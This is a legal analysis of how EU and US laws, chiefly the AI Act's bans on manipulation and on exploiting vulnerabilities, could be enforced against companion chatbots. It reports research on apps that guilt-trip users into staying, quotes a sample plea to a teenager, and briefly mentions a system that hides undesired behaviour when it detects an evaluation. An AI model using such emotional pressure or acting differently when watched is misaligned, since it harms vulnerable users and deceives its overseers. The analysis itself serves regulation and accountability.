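# Enforcing legal bans on AI that exploits psychological vulnerabilities

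## What the laws prohibit and who enforces them

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that manipulate people or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic situation, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Several older laws cover much of the same conduct. EU consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices, the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation governs the use of personal data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce bans on unfair and deceptive business practices. These laws differ in whom they bind and how much authorities must prove, so the same act can clearly breach one law but be very hard to challenge under another.

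In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old talks every evening with a companion chatbot, a conversational AI designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. At eleven o'clock the teenager types that it is time for bed, and the chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The teenager apologises and stays another forty minutes.

The teenager is invented, but the reply comes from research on real apps. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user, sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular companion apps and sorted the answers by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers used a manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. About a fifth of those implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish,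 gave no manipulative answers, which suggests that a company can build a companion that doesn't manipulate users into staying.

The app in this example is legally an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even if the app is free. A deployer is a person or organization that uses the system professionally, such as a school that gives the chatbot to its pupils. The teenager is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

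The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This is narrower than the broad meaning of vulnerability, which is a reduced ability to judge or resist influence. A fifteen-year-old is covered because of age, but a lonely or recently bereaved adult is not clearly covered, and an authority would probably have to rely on the separate ban on manipulation.

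Manipulation is harder to define, because ordinary persuasion also appeals to feelings. Roughly, persuasion gives a person something to consider. If the chatbot had pointed out that the teenager wanted to revise for a test and had not started, the teenager could have checked that and decided. The plea instead relies on the teenager's reluctance to hurt someone. As a practical check, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In their experiment, enjoyment did not explain the longer stays, and three quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell said again that they wanted to leave. The second finding is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since people often say goodbye twice out of politeness.

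A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. A familiar example is a refusal button labelled "No, I like paying full price". A chatbot can apply similar pressure in conversation by making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. An investigator can take a screenshot of the button that every customer sees, but the conversation is different each time.

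### The laws that could reach the conduct

| Law | Whom it binds | What an authority or claimant must show | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 bans | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Manipulation or exploitation that distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
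| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) | Businesses dealing with consumers | An unfair practice likely to change a consumer's decision | National consumer authorities and courts | Varies by country; in coordinated cross-border cases the ceiling must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | A manipulative interface, or missing protection for minors or against wider risks | National coordinators; the Commission for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
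| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | No legal basis for using the data, or a missing safeguard | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| US federal law: FTC Act, section 5 | Most businesses | A misleading practice that matters to consumers' choices, or likely substantial injury | FTC | Usually no fine for a first breach; about $53,000 per violation (2025 rate) for breaking an FTC order or certain rules |
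| US state law, such as California's SB 243 | Businesses; under SB 243, operators of companion chatbots | An unfair or deceptive practice; under SB 243, a missing safeguard | State attorneys general; under SB 243, injured users | Varies by state; under SB 243, actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

These laws can apply together. Article 5(8) of the AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves prohibitions under other EU law in place. The Commission's Guidelines on the bans, which do not bind courts, add that a practice the AI Act does not prohibit may still be unlawful under data protection law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. However, the DSA's platform duties apply only to services that spread their users' content to the public, so they are more likely to cover an app full of user-made public characters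 than a private one-to-one companion.

The AI Act has the largest maximum fine in the table, but mainly for big companies, whose maximum is the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two. A start-up with €40 million in turnover would face at most €2.8 million under the AI Act and up to €20 million under the GDPR.

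Which authority enforces the AI Act against an app depends partly on who made the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising parts of the Act, handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. It also handles systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. The AI Office would therefore handle a companion app from a company that uses its own general-purpose model, while a nearly identical app built on another firm's model would normally go to a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes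 a 2026 amendment that expanded the AI Office's share, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance.

Countries may divide the national share of enforcement further. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a bill that Ireland published in February 2026, which would assign online platforms to the media regulator, financial services to the central bank, and other parts of the bans to the data protection commission.

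National authorities have strong powers on paper. They can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Individuals can start a case too. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* takes complaints about systems under the AI Office's exclusive control from people who give their name, the country and a detailed description of the alleged breach. A parent complaining about an app is unlikely to know whose model it runs on, and may well write to the wrong body. The Office can pass the complaint on if the parent agrees.

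### Three levels of proof

The outcome of a case depends more on what an authority has to prove than on the size of the fine. The requirements fall into three levels: serious harm, a likely effect on a decision, and a missing safeguard.

To enforce either of the AI Act's two bans, an authority has to show manipulation or exploitation, a material distortion (a substantial change in behaviour), and significant harm, which means serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm that has happened or is reasonably likely. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a ban applies only if all these conditions are met. Its example for children is an AI toy that encourages them to complete risky challenges likely to injure them. The danger is visible in the toy's request. Forty minutes of lost sleep is not serious harm, so an authority that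 took up the bedtime conversation would need to show something worse building up over months, or good reason to expect it. The FTC's test for unfair practices also requires substantial injury, though small losses spread over many consumers can add up to one.

Consumer law mostly sets a lower bar. Under the UCPD, the main test is whether a practice is likely to lead the average consumer, who is reasonably informed, observant and careful, to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. If a company could foresee that its practice would particularly affect a vulnerable group, the test is applied to the average member of that group, here an ordinary teenager. Neither this test nor the FTC's test for deception requires that anyone was actually harmed.

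Under other rules, an investigator only has to show that a required safeguard is missing. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine for companies at €15 million or 3% of global turnover. An investigator can open the app and look for the notice. Much of the DSA and the GDPR works the same way. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a €5 million GDPR fine in Italy against the companion app Replika, based partly on age checks. Such a case can succeed without evidence that any child stayed longer than intended. California's SB 243 also consists largely of required safeguards, and Mills points out that users can sue under it without waiting for a regulator, although they must show that the breach injured them.

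A missing safeguard is easier to prove, but a company can fix the violation by adding the safeguard, and the conduct that worried people may continue. For example, a chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and then, in the next line, beg a teenager to stay.

### Why causation is hard to prove when a system adapts

Where a law depends on harm or on a changed decision, someone has to connect what the chatbot wrote with what the person did. This is manageable for an ordinary dark pattern. Every visitor sees the same button, so a researcher can show it to a randomly chosen half of a group, show the other half a neutral version, and attribute the difference in outcome to the wording. In a randomised experiment of this kind by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 American adults talked with a chatbot for fifteen minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative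 ones. People stayed an average of 16 seconds after the neutral farewell, 42 seconds after the plea in the bedtime example, and 98 seconds after a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Because the replies were assigned at random, they are the best explanation for the difference.

The experiment could isolate the effect of the farewell because everyone in a group got the same one, from a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. A commercial companion, however, composes its reply from the conversation so far and often from stored information about the user. The message that kept the teenager up may never have gone to anyone else, so there is no comparison group to show what the teenager would have done if the chatbot had just said good night.

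The user and the chatbot also influence each other. An unhappy teenager may write more and in a needier tone. The chatbot replies in the same tone, and the teenager writes even more. After six months, the logs show heavy use, clingy replies from the chatbot and low mood together, and the company can reasonably argue that the low mood came first. Comparing this teenager with happier users does not resolve the question, because happier users would have drawn different replies.

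People who received the plea stayed for an average of 42 seconds, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely they differed, was 91 seconds. Nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, so a spread that wide suggests that most people left quickly and a few stayed for minutes. A law on vulnerability is about those few, and we cannot tell from an experiment on adults whether a lonely fifteen-year-old would be among them. Guilt did not explain the longer stays in this study. The researchers had half expected this, because guilt tends to arise in established relationships and these conversations were short. Guilt may matter more for a teenager who talks to the same companion every evening.

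A behavioural audit, which feeds a system planned inputs and records how it responds, has the same problem. De Freitas and colleagues said each goodbye from a new account or in a fresh conversation, so that an app's memory of one exchange would not affect the next. This was sensible, and it shows that the tactics appear after only four exchanges, as something close to default behaviour. But it leaves unknown what the same apps write to a user with six months of stored conversations.

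Access to the company's files would help only partly. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action. Documents might show that a provider tuned its chatbot for longer sessions without explaining why the chatbot wrote a particular sentence to a particular teenager. Under the AI Act, however, harm need only be "reasonably likely", so an authority can argue from evidence about groups of people without reconstructing one person's conversation. It would still have to persuade a court that findings from fifteen-minute chats with American adults apply to European teenagers after months of use.

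## The EU AI Act's two bans, element by element

Article 5(1) of the AI Act contains the two bans as points (a) and (b). Point (a) prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Point (b) protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of such harm.

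The table sets out the conditions, all of which an authority has to establish.

| Condition | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation of vulnerability | Guidelines, paragraphs (February 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same | 60–62, 98–100 |
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Use of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | 63–75, 101–112 |
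| Behaviour | The objective or effect of material distortion, through an appreciably impaired ability to decide | The objective or effect of material distortion | 76–84, 113 |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person, someone else or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person or someone else | 85–93, 114–121 |
| Causal link | A plausible link from technique to behaviour to harm | A plausible link from exploitation to behaviour to harm | 61, 94–97, 99 |

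The last column refers to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the fullest official interpretation of the two bans. The Commission lists four conditions and discusses the causal link separately, so the Future of Privacy Forum counts the link as a fifth.

The Commission approved the Guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The European Commission (2025) explained in the covering document that translation into all EU languages would take time and that formal adoption would come later. The Commission formally adopted the Guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), and the Bundesnetzagentur dates the complete set of translations to 29 July. The language versions are on the Commission's web page *Commission publishes the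 Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. A company can therefore dispute any of the Commission's readings in court. To support its case, it could cite paragraph 57, where the Commission advises interpreting all the Act's bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

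### From "subliminal" to "manipulative or deceptive"

The first ban in the Commission's original draft, from April 2021, covered only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" used to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, gave the example of a toy with a voice assistant that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021). This is an odd example of a subliminal technique, since the child would hear every word. It fits better under the draft's second ban, which protected vulnerable groups "such as children or persons with disabilities" (Future of Life Institute, 2022, quoting the Commission's explanation).

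Some critics thought even this was too much. Grady (2022) argued in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* that the ban rested on unfounded fears of mind control, that other laws already protected people enough, and that it would hold back legitimate uses of AI. Part of this criticism has held up. Krook (2025), who wants stronger rules on chatbots, also notes in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that researchers doubt whether subliminal techniques work at all. A ban limited to them would have targeted a practice that may barely exist and missed a chatbot that openly begs its user to stay.

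The European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes several extensions in the final text to Parliament, including coverage of manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, financial and economic harm, and vulnerability due to a person's social or economic situation. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to.

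The final ban on manipulation covers many more techniques than the 2021 draft did, but the negotiators made other conditions stricter. The draft required "physical or psychological harm", whereas the final text requires "significant harm", and point (a) now also requires an appreciably impaired ability to decide.

### Three kinds of technique

Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing. The European Commission mentions images shown too briefly to register and words hidden under other sounds. It also imagines a game headset that reads brain activity and secretly trains the player's brain to reveal bank details. These examples don't look much like a chatbot, whose messages users read consciously. Krook suggests that a chatbot might still use subliminal techniques through priming, where exposure to one idea makes related thoughts or actions more likely, but expects this would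 be very hard to prove in court.

Manipulative techniques are more relevant to chatbots. The Commission understands these as techniques designed or objectively aimed to steer behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. They typically exploit a bias, a psychological weakness or a difficult situation. Examples in the Guidelines are background sound that makes users anxious and messages tailored to someone's personal data or weaknesses. Recital 29, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot resist. It would therefore be no defence that the fifteen-year-old in the bedtime conversation recognised the chatbot's message as a plea to stay.

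Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. One example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. The Commission also includes a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Telling users they are talking to an AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that people may still be deceived.

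An authority could argue that the bedtime plea is both deceptive and manipulative. "I exist solely for you" is untrue of a commercial product with many users, and it puts pressure on the teenager's conscience. One kind of technique is enough, but the Commission expects combinations to have a stronger effect.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. In paragraphs 69 and 73, the Commission says that it also covers techniques that a system picked up in training. A model can pick them up from its training text, which may contain many examples of manipulation. Developers also commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers with the best ratings. If flattery or emotional pressure earns good ratings, the model can learn to use it.

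Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. The Commission says that hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate by mistake, may also fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The Guidelines contain no test for telling a learned technique from an incidental one. Clingy farewells might be incidental if they appear in a few conversations out of a million, but they are hard to call incidental if they appear in a third.

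Persuasion remains legal, even when it appeals to emotion. According to the Commission, persuasion is open about its aims, relies on accurate information and tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation tends to benefit the manipulator. An app may use subliminal methods to help people learn a language faster if they know about the methods and have freely agreed to them. But an advertiser manipulates people if it secretly reads their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a company that complies with data protection and consumer law is less likely to be manipulating people.

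### Material distortion without intent

The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so either is enough. The objective may be the provider's or the deployer's. It may also be the system's own, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives that nobody programmed. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the "intended purpose" that a provider states in its manuals and advertising, where it is unlikely to mention manipulation.

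If there was no such objective, an authority can rely on the effect. The European Commission adds in paragraph 84 that the effect need not have happened yet, as long as the circumstances, the science and any information about the system's real-life impact sufficiently indicate that the system is capable of it. Its example is a well-being chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no appropriate precautions.

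The Commission's view that a likely distortion of behaviour is enough is one of its most helpful readings for authorities, but a company would have good reason to challenge it. The Commission takes the idea from the UCPD, which expressly covers practices that are only likely to distort behaviour. In point (a) of the AI Act, "reasonably likely" applies to the harm. The wording on behaviour refers to impairing people's ability to decide, "thereby causing them" to decide differently, which suggests that somebody must actually have made a different decision. But the Act also bans placing such a system on the market, when nobody may have used it yet, and requiring actual victims would make that part of the ban nearly useless.

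Under point (a), a technique materially distorts behaviour only if it substantially reduces a person's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision, so a minor influence does not count. The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Few people understand that much about any chatbot they use, so the argument in a real case is likely to be about how much the technique further reduced their ability to decide.

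The test is normally whether the technique is likely to have this effect on an average member of the group the system targets. However, paragraph 81 allows an authority to consider a specific individual when the average is a poor guide, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. The group approach suits a standard farewell that every user receives, while the individual approach suits a message that a companion chatbot composed from six months of one teenager's confidences. Under the individual approach, it is less of a problem that no comparable group of users received the same message, but the authority has only a single life history to rely on, and the company can look for other explanations in it.

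### When harm is significant

The European Commission counts injuries, deaths, serious effects on health and the destruction of property as significant physical harm, and it puts systems that encourage suicide, self-harm or violent crime above the threshold as well. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually fall below it. Psychological harm is harder to place because it can build up slowly and is difficult to measure. For every kind of harm, the Commission suggests five factors:

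- how severe the harm is, including the way different harms combine, such as anxiety that leads to insomnia
- the context, including the existing state of affairs, and the cumulative effect of many actions
- how many people the harm affects and how intensely
- how vulnerable those people are, since a harm that seems minor for adults may be unacceptable for children
- how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible, although short-lived effects may count if they occur frequently

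The Commission gives no numerical threshold for any of these factors. It derived them by analogy from other EU law, and the two court rulings it cites are about protected nature sites. *Waddenvereniging* concerned cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, and *Sweetman* concerned a road scheme near Galway. These rulings offer some guidance on permanent and cumulative damage, but they are little help to a court deciding how much anxiety or lost sleep is significant.

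The number of people affected also has a limited role, because the Commission says that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". If each of a million people loses ten minutes of sleep on one night because of an app, the harm is not significant just because so many people are affected. The same app could still meet the threshold by keeping one child awake every night for months.

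The Guidelines give two examples of companion apps whose designs are hard to tell apart. Both apps imitate human traits and keep users engaged. Paragraph 88 illustrates psychological harm with an app that uses emotional cues to influence people's feelings and opinions. It makes them emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, and the possible results include suicidal behaviour. The app in paragraph 134 is outside the ban because it does not use other manipulative or deceptive practices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency.

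A human-like personality and long sessions are therefore not enough. The bedtime app looks more like the first example because of its guilt-inducing farewells, but an authority would still have to show that dependency or another serious harm was a likely result. This should be easier if the users are children. In paragraph 116, the Commission describes a system that simulates emotional responses, fosters an unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they stay. It names anxiety, dependency and poorer social skills as possible harms.

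### Foreseeable harm and the provider's precautions

The technique has to lead to the distorted behaviour, and the behaviour has to lead to the harm. The European Commission asks for a plausible, or reasonably likely, causal link at both steps. An authority therefore does not need certainty and can act before anyone is harmed.

The Commission then considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent or reduce it. The standard is objective, so a company is not excused because its staff never thought about the risk. The Commission recommends measures such as clear information about what the system can and cannot do, user controls, compliance with other relevant laws, and good industry practice. It also says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say in whose favour.

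Harm from outside causes does not count if the company could neither foresee nor control them. In the Commission's example, a provider has tested its system and tried to reduce manipulative effects, but a user becomes depressed because of events in their personal life unknown to the provider.

The Commission reads precautions into the words "reasonably likely" in Article 5(1), although the text does not mention them. This gives providers something close to a due-care defence. It rewards companies for testing their products, but it could also reward them for paperwork unless authorities insist that an "appropriate" measure is one that works. A crisis hotline number under a message that encourages self-harm is a measure, but it may leave the harm about as likely as before.

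### Exploiting a vulnerability

Under point (b), an authority has to show that the system exploits a vulnerability, but it does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The European Commission defines exploiting a vulnerability as objectively making use of it in a way that harms the person or others. The vulnerability must also be "due to" the person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.

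Age covers everyone under 18 as well as older people. One of the Commission's examples is a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and hands out personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Its examples for older people include scams that exploit reduced cognitive capacity. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that hinders someone's participation in society. A therapy chatbot would exploit disability if it steered users with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products. An app does not exploit disabled people merely because they cannot use it.

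The third group is the least settled. Recital 29 gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples, and the Commission adds that temporary circumstances such as unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status may also qualify. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone may experience it. Point (b) might still cover a lonely eighty-year-old, but the authority would have to link the vulnerability to age.

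The Commission says that point (a) may cover the exploitation of loneliness instead. The authority would then need to identify one of the three kinds of technique and show that it appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Point (b) does not require proof of this impairment because, in the Commission's view, the listed vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions. For a fifteen-year-old, the authority could therefore concentrate on whether the chatbot substantially changed the teenager's behaviour.

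When both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at which aspect is dominant. Point (a) covers a trick that works on people regardless of their vulnerabilities, even if some victims are children. Point (b) covers a system that targets children or aims to exploit their weaknesses as children.

### A loan advertisement, condition by condition

The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. Suppose a lender buys such a system to promote a high-interest loan. The system learns that people with overdue bills are most likely to respond in the last days before payday and shows them the advertisement then.

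The conduct is easy to establish. The lender is a deployer because it uses the system professionally, and the firm that developed and sold the system is the provider. The ban applies to each within its own responsibilities.

The vulnerability is over-indebtedness, which may count even if it is temporary. The system exploits it by selecting people because of their debts. Selecting them by postcode would be much the same if the postcodes closely matched the vulnerable group. According to the Commission, phone brand, city size and travel habits would match too loosely. A system also does not automatically exploit poor people because biased training data led it to affect them more than others. That changes if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, but fails to correct it.

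The argument about behaviour is harder. The lender will say that people short of money look for loans anyway. The authority has to show that the targeting and timing plausibly led people to borrow when they would otherwise have waited, asked a creditor for more time or gone to a debt adviser. It does not have to prove that the lender intended this, or that the advertisement appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

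The harm is financial. A high-rate loan, on top of bills the borrower already cannot pay, may take years to clear, and each missed payment adds to the debt. The borrower's existing debts and vulnerability also count towards the harm being significant. A small loan repaid on payday with a modest fee would probably not cause significant harm.

The lender could hardly dispute the causal link by claiming that default was unforeseeable, because its system singled out people with overdue bills. Its position would be better if it had excluded these people from the campaign or refused loans they could not afford. The same targeting could be lawful for a different product. The Commission accepts that banks may use a client's age or economic situation in their systems if they comply with the relevant laws and the systems are designed to protect and support vulnerable clients. An offer to refinance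 expensive debts at a lower rate could meet that description.

### Objections to the wording

Academic critics mostly fear that the ban on manipulation covers too little, and much of their concern is about the word "purposefully". *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) says the word implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose", and Krook calls purposeful manipulation by a chatbot an exceptionally high bar. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) also objects to the verb "deploys", arguing that both words treat a statistical process as a person with a strategy. Investigators may then ask what the system intended, when they should ask what outputs it produced and which people configured it.

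The Commission answers that a technique can be manipulative because of what it objectively aims at, even when the system learned it in training. In practice, this is close to the analysis of outputs and effects that Lasser-Chere and colleagues recommend. Recital 29 partly supports the Commission, since it says the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. But a company could accept that no intent to harm is required and still argue that someone must have intended the manipulation.

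The Commission's reading is better because the legislators added the words "or the effect" to the ban. Those words would add very little in manipulation cases if someone always had to intend the manipulation. The Commission also treats "purposefully" as describing only manipulative techniques and lists deceptive ones separately, so an authority that cannot show any purpose may still rely on deception. A court might still read "purposefully" literally, especially if it follows the Commission's own advice to read the bans narrowly.

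Critics also consider the harm threshold too high. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the conditions demanding and some of them highly subjective. Krook applies point (a) to the case of a Belgian man who took his own life after talking for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blamed the chatbot. Krook doubts the ban would apply, because the man was already in despair and the conversations were arguably abstract or religious. Krook also thinks the absence of a criminal or civil case may reflect a lack of evidence.

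A death is clearly significant harm, so the main question in this case is causation. Krook compares it with the death of the British teenager Molly Russell, where a coroner found that the negative effects of online content had played a part. That finding does not bind any EU court, but in it an official attributed serious harm to an accumulation of material rather than to a single message. Krook relied partly on Parliament's 2023 draft, and the later Guidelines require only a plausible link. That would make the Belgian case somewhat easier than Krook expected, though the man's earlier despair would remain the obvious defence.

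The threshold matters more for slow and less dramatic harm. In the Guidelines, the Commission calls for a narrow reading of the bans, but also for a precautionary approach where children or other vulnerable groups may suffer significant harm. It does not say which should prevail in a close case. Its example of the addictive game favours children, since the consequences it lists include lack of sleep, poor concentration and worse results at school. A teenager who suffered all of these after months of using a companion chatbot would have a reasonable case under the Guidelines.

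Li and colleagues describe chatbots that mislead without saying anything false, by agreeing with whatever the user believes, selecting the facts that favour one opinion, or working a recommendation into an otherwise accurate answer. They argue that the ban does not cover such influence because point (a) applies only to manipulation that is intentional and subliminal.

That is too pessimistic if the Commission is right. Subliminal techniques are only one of the three kinds of technique the ban covers, and a manipulative technique need not contain a false statement. The Commission also notes that the Court of Justice has found, in consumer law, that accurate information can be misleading if a business presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

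Li and colleagues have a stronger argument about influence that is spread thinly over many conversations. A general tendency to agree with users may look more like incidental behaviour than a technique. The harm may also be of a kind the bans don't cover. If a chatbot repeatedly assures an investor that a reckless plan is sound, and the investor loses their savings, an authority can point to a financial loss. Li and colleagues also see a loss when a chatbot gradually makes the opinions of millions of people more alike, but that is hard to describe as significant physical, psychological, financial or economic harm to anyone in particular.

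## The AI Act bans in practice since February 2025

As of 5 December 2026, almost two years after the two bans took effect, no decision under either is known. General searches also found no complaint or investigation under point (a) or (b), although they could have missed a case that a national regulator announced only in its own language. The Commission's interpretations of "purposefully" and "significant harm" therefore remain untested. Much of the delay comes from the Act's timetable.

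### When the bans became enforceable

Article 113 of the Act sets different starting dates for different chapters. The bans took effect first, the penalties six months later, and the investigative powers a year after that.

| Date | What began or begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | The penalty provisions; also the deadline for countries to designate their authorities |
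| 27 July 2026 | Collective actions by consumer organisations |
| 2 August 2026 | Complaints, investigations and the other market surveillance rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfake tools |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |

Sources disagree about when enforcement started because the fines and the powers needed to investigate took effect on different dates. The Future of Privacy Forum says that national authorities could enforce the bans from 2 August 2025, when the fines took effect. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the bans, gives 2 August 2026, when the investigative powers took effect. In the year between, a country could have had a fine in its law without the Act's procedure for establishing a violation. The Commission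 noted in its Guidelines that individuals could already ask a national court for an injunction.

Article 99(3) sets the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of turnover. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models and prohibited practices together, and gives a maximum of €15 million or 3%. That lower limit applies to providers of general-purpose models, as Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports.

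### From a complaint to a fine

The parent of the fifteen-year-old in the bedtime conversation could complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which allows any person or organisation to do so. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the parent to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people can take a data protection authority to court if it fails to handle their complaint.

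If the AI Office supervises the app, the parent can complain through its online form. The form does not cover breaches of other EU laws or of national law, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, so a parent who thinks the chatbot also violates consumer law would have to report that elsewhere. The European Commission also runs an anonymous whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. An employee might know what the company trained its chatbot to achieve, which a parent would struggle to find out.

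Under Article 79, a national authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must pay particular attention to risks for vulnerable groups. If it finds a violation, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. A company could comply by removing the guilt-inducing farewells, for example. If the company does not do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the app in its own country, and must then notify the Commission and the other member states.

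The other countries have 30 days to object to a national authority's restrictions, compared with three months for most other violations of the Act. If nobody objects, the restrictions count as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If somebody objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to decide within 60 days of the notification. If the Commission sides with the authority, the restrictions extend to the whole EU. Otherwise, the country must lift them.

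One determined national authority could therefore get a companion app removed from the entire EU market within a few months of finding a violation. But 60 days is a short time to settle a dispute about how months of conversations affected a teenager, so the authority would need its evidence of causation and harm ready before it notified anyone.

When setting a fine, an authority considers how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and what damage they suffered. It also considers whether other authorities have already fined the company for the same conduct, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that never intended to manipulate anyone can therefore argue for a smaller fine. The 2026 amendment introduced lower maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies somewhat larger than small and medium-sized firms, but these lower maximums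 do not apply to prohibited practices (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Consumer organisations can go to court without waiting for a regulator. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce under the EU's Representative Actions Directive. To get an injunction, they must prove the violation, but not that individual consumers suffered a loss or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. They cannot inspect a company, although a court can order it to disclose evidence. Compensation is harder to obtain because the directive creates no right to it, so claimants need a basis in other EU or national law.

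### What an inspector can demand

The Commission mentions access to data sets and source code on its page for market surveillance authorities, but Articles 74(12) and (13) of the Act grant this access only for high-risk systems. An authority can get source code only if it needs the code to check the high-risk requirements and has exhausted other ways of testing the system.

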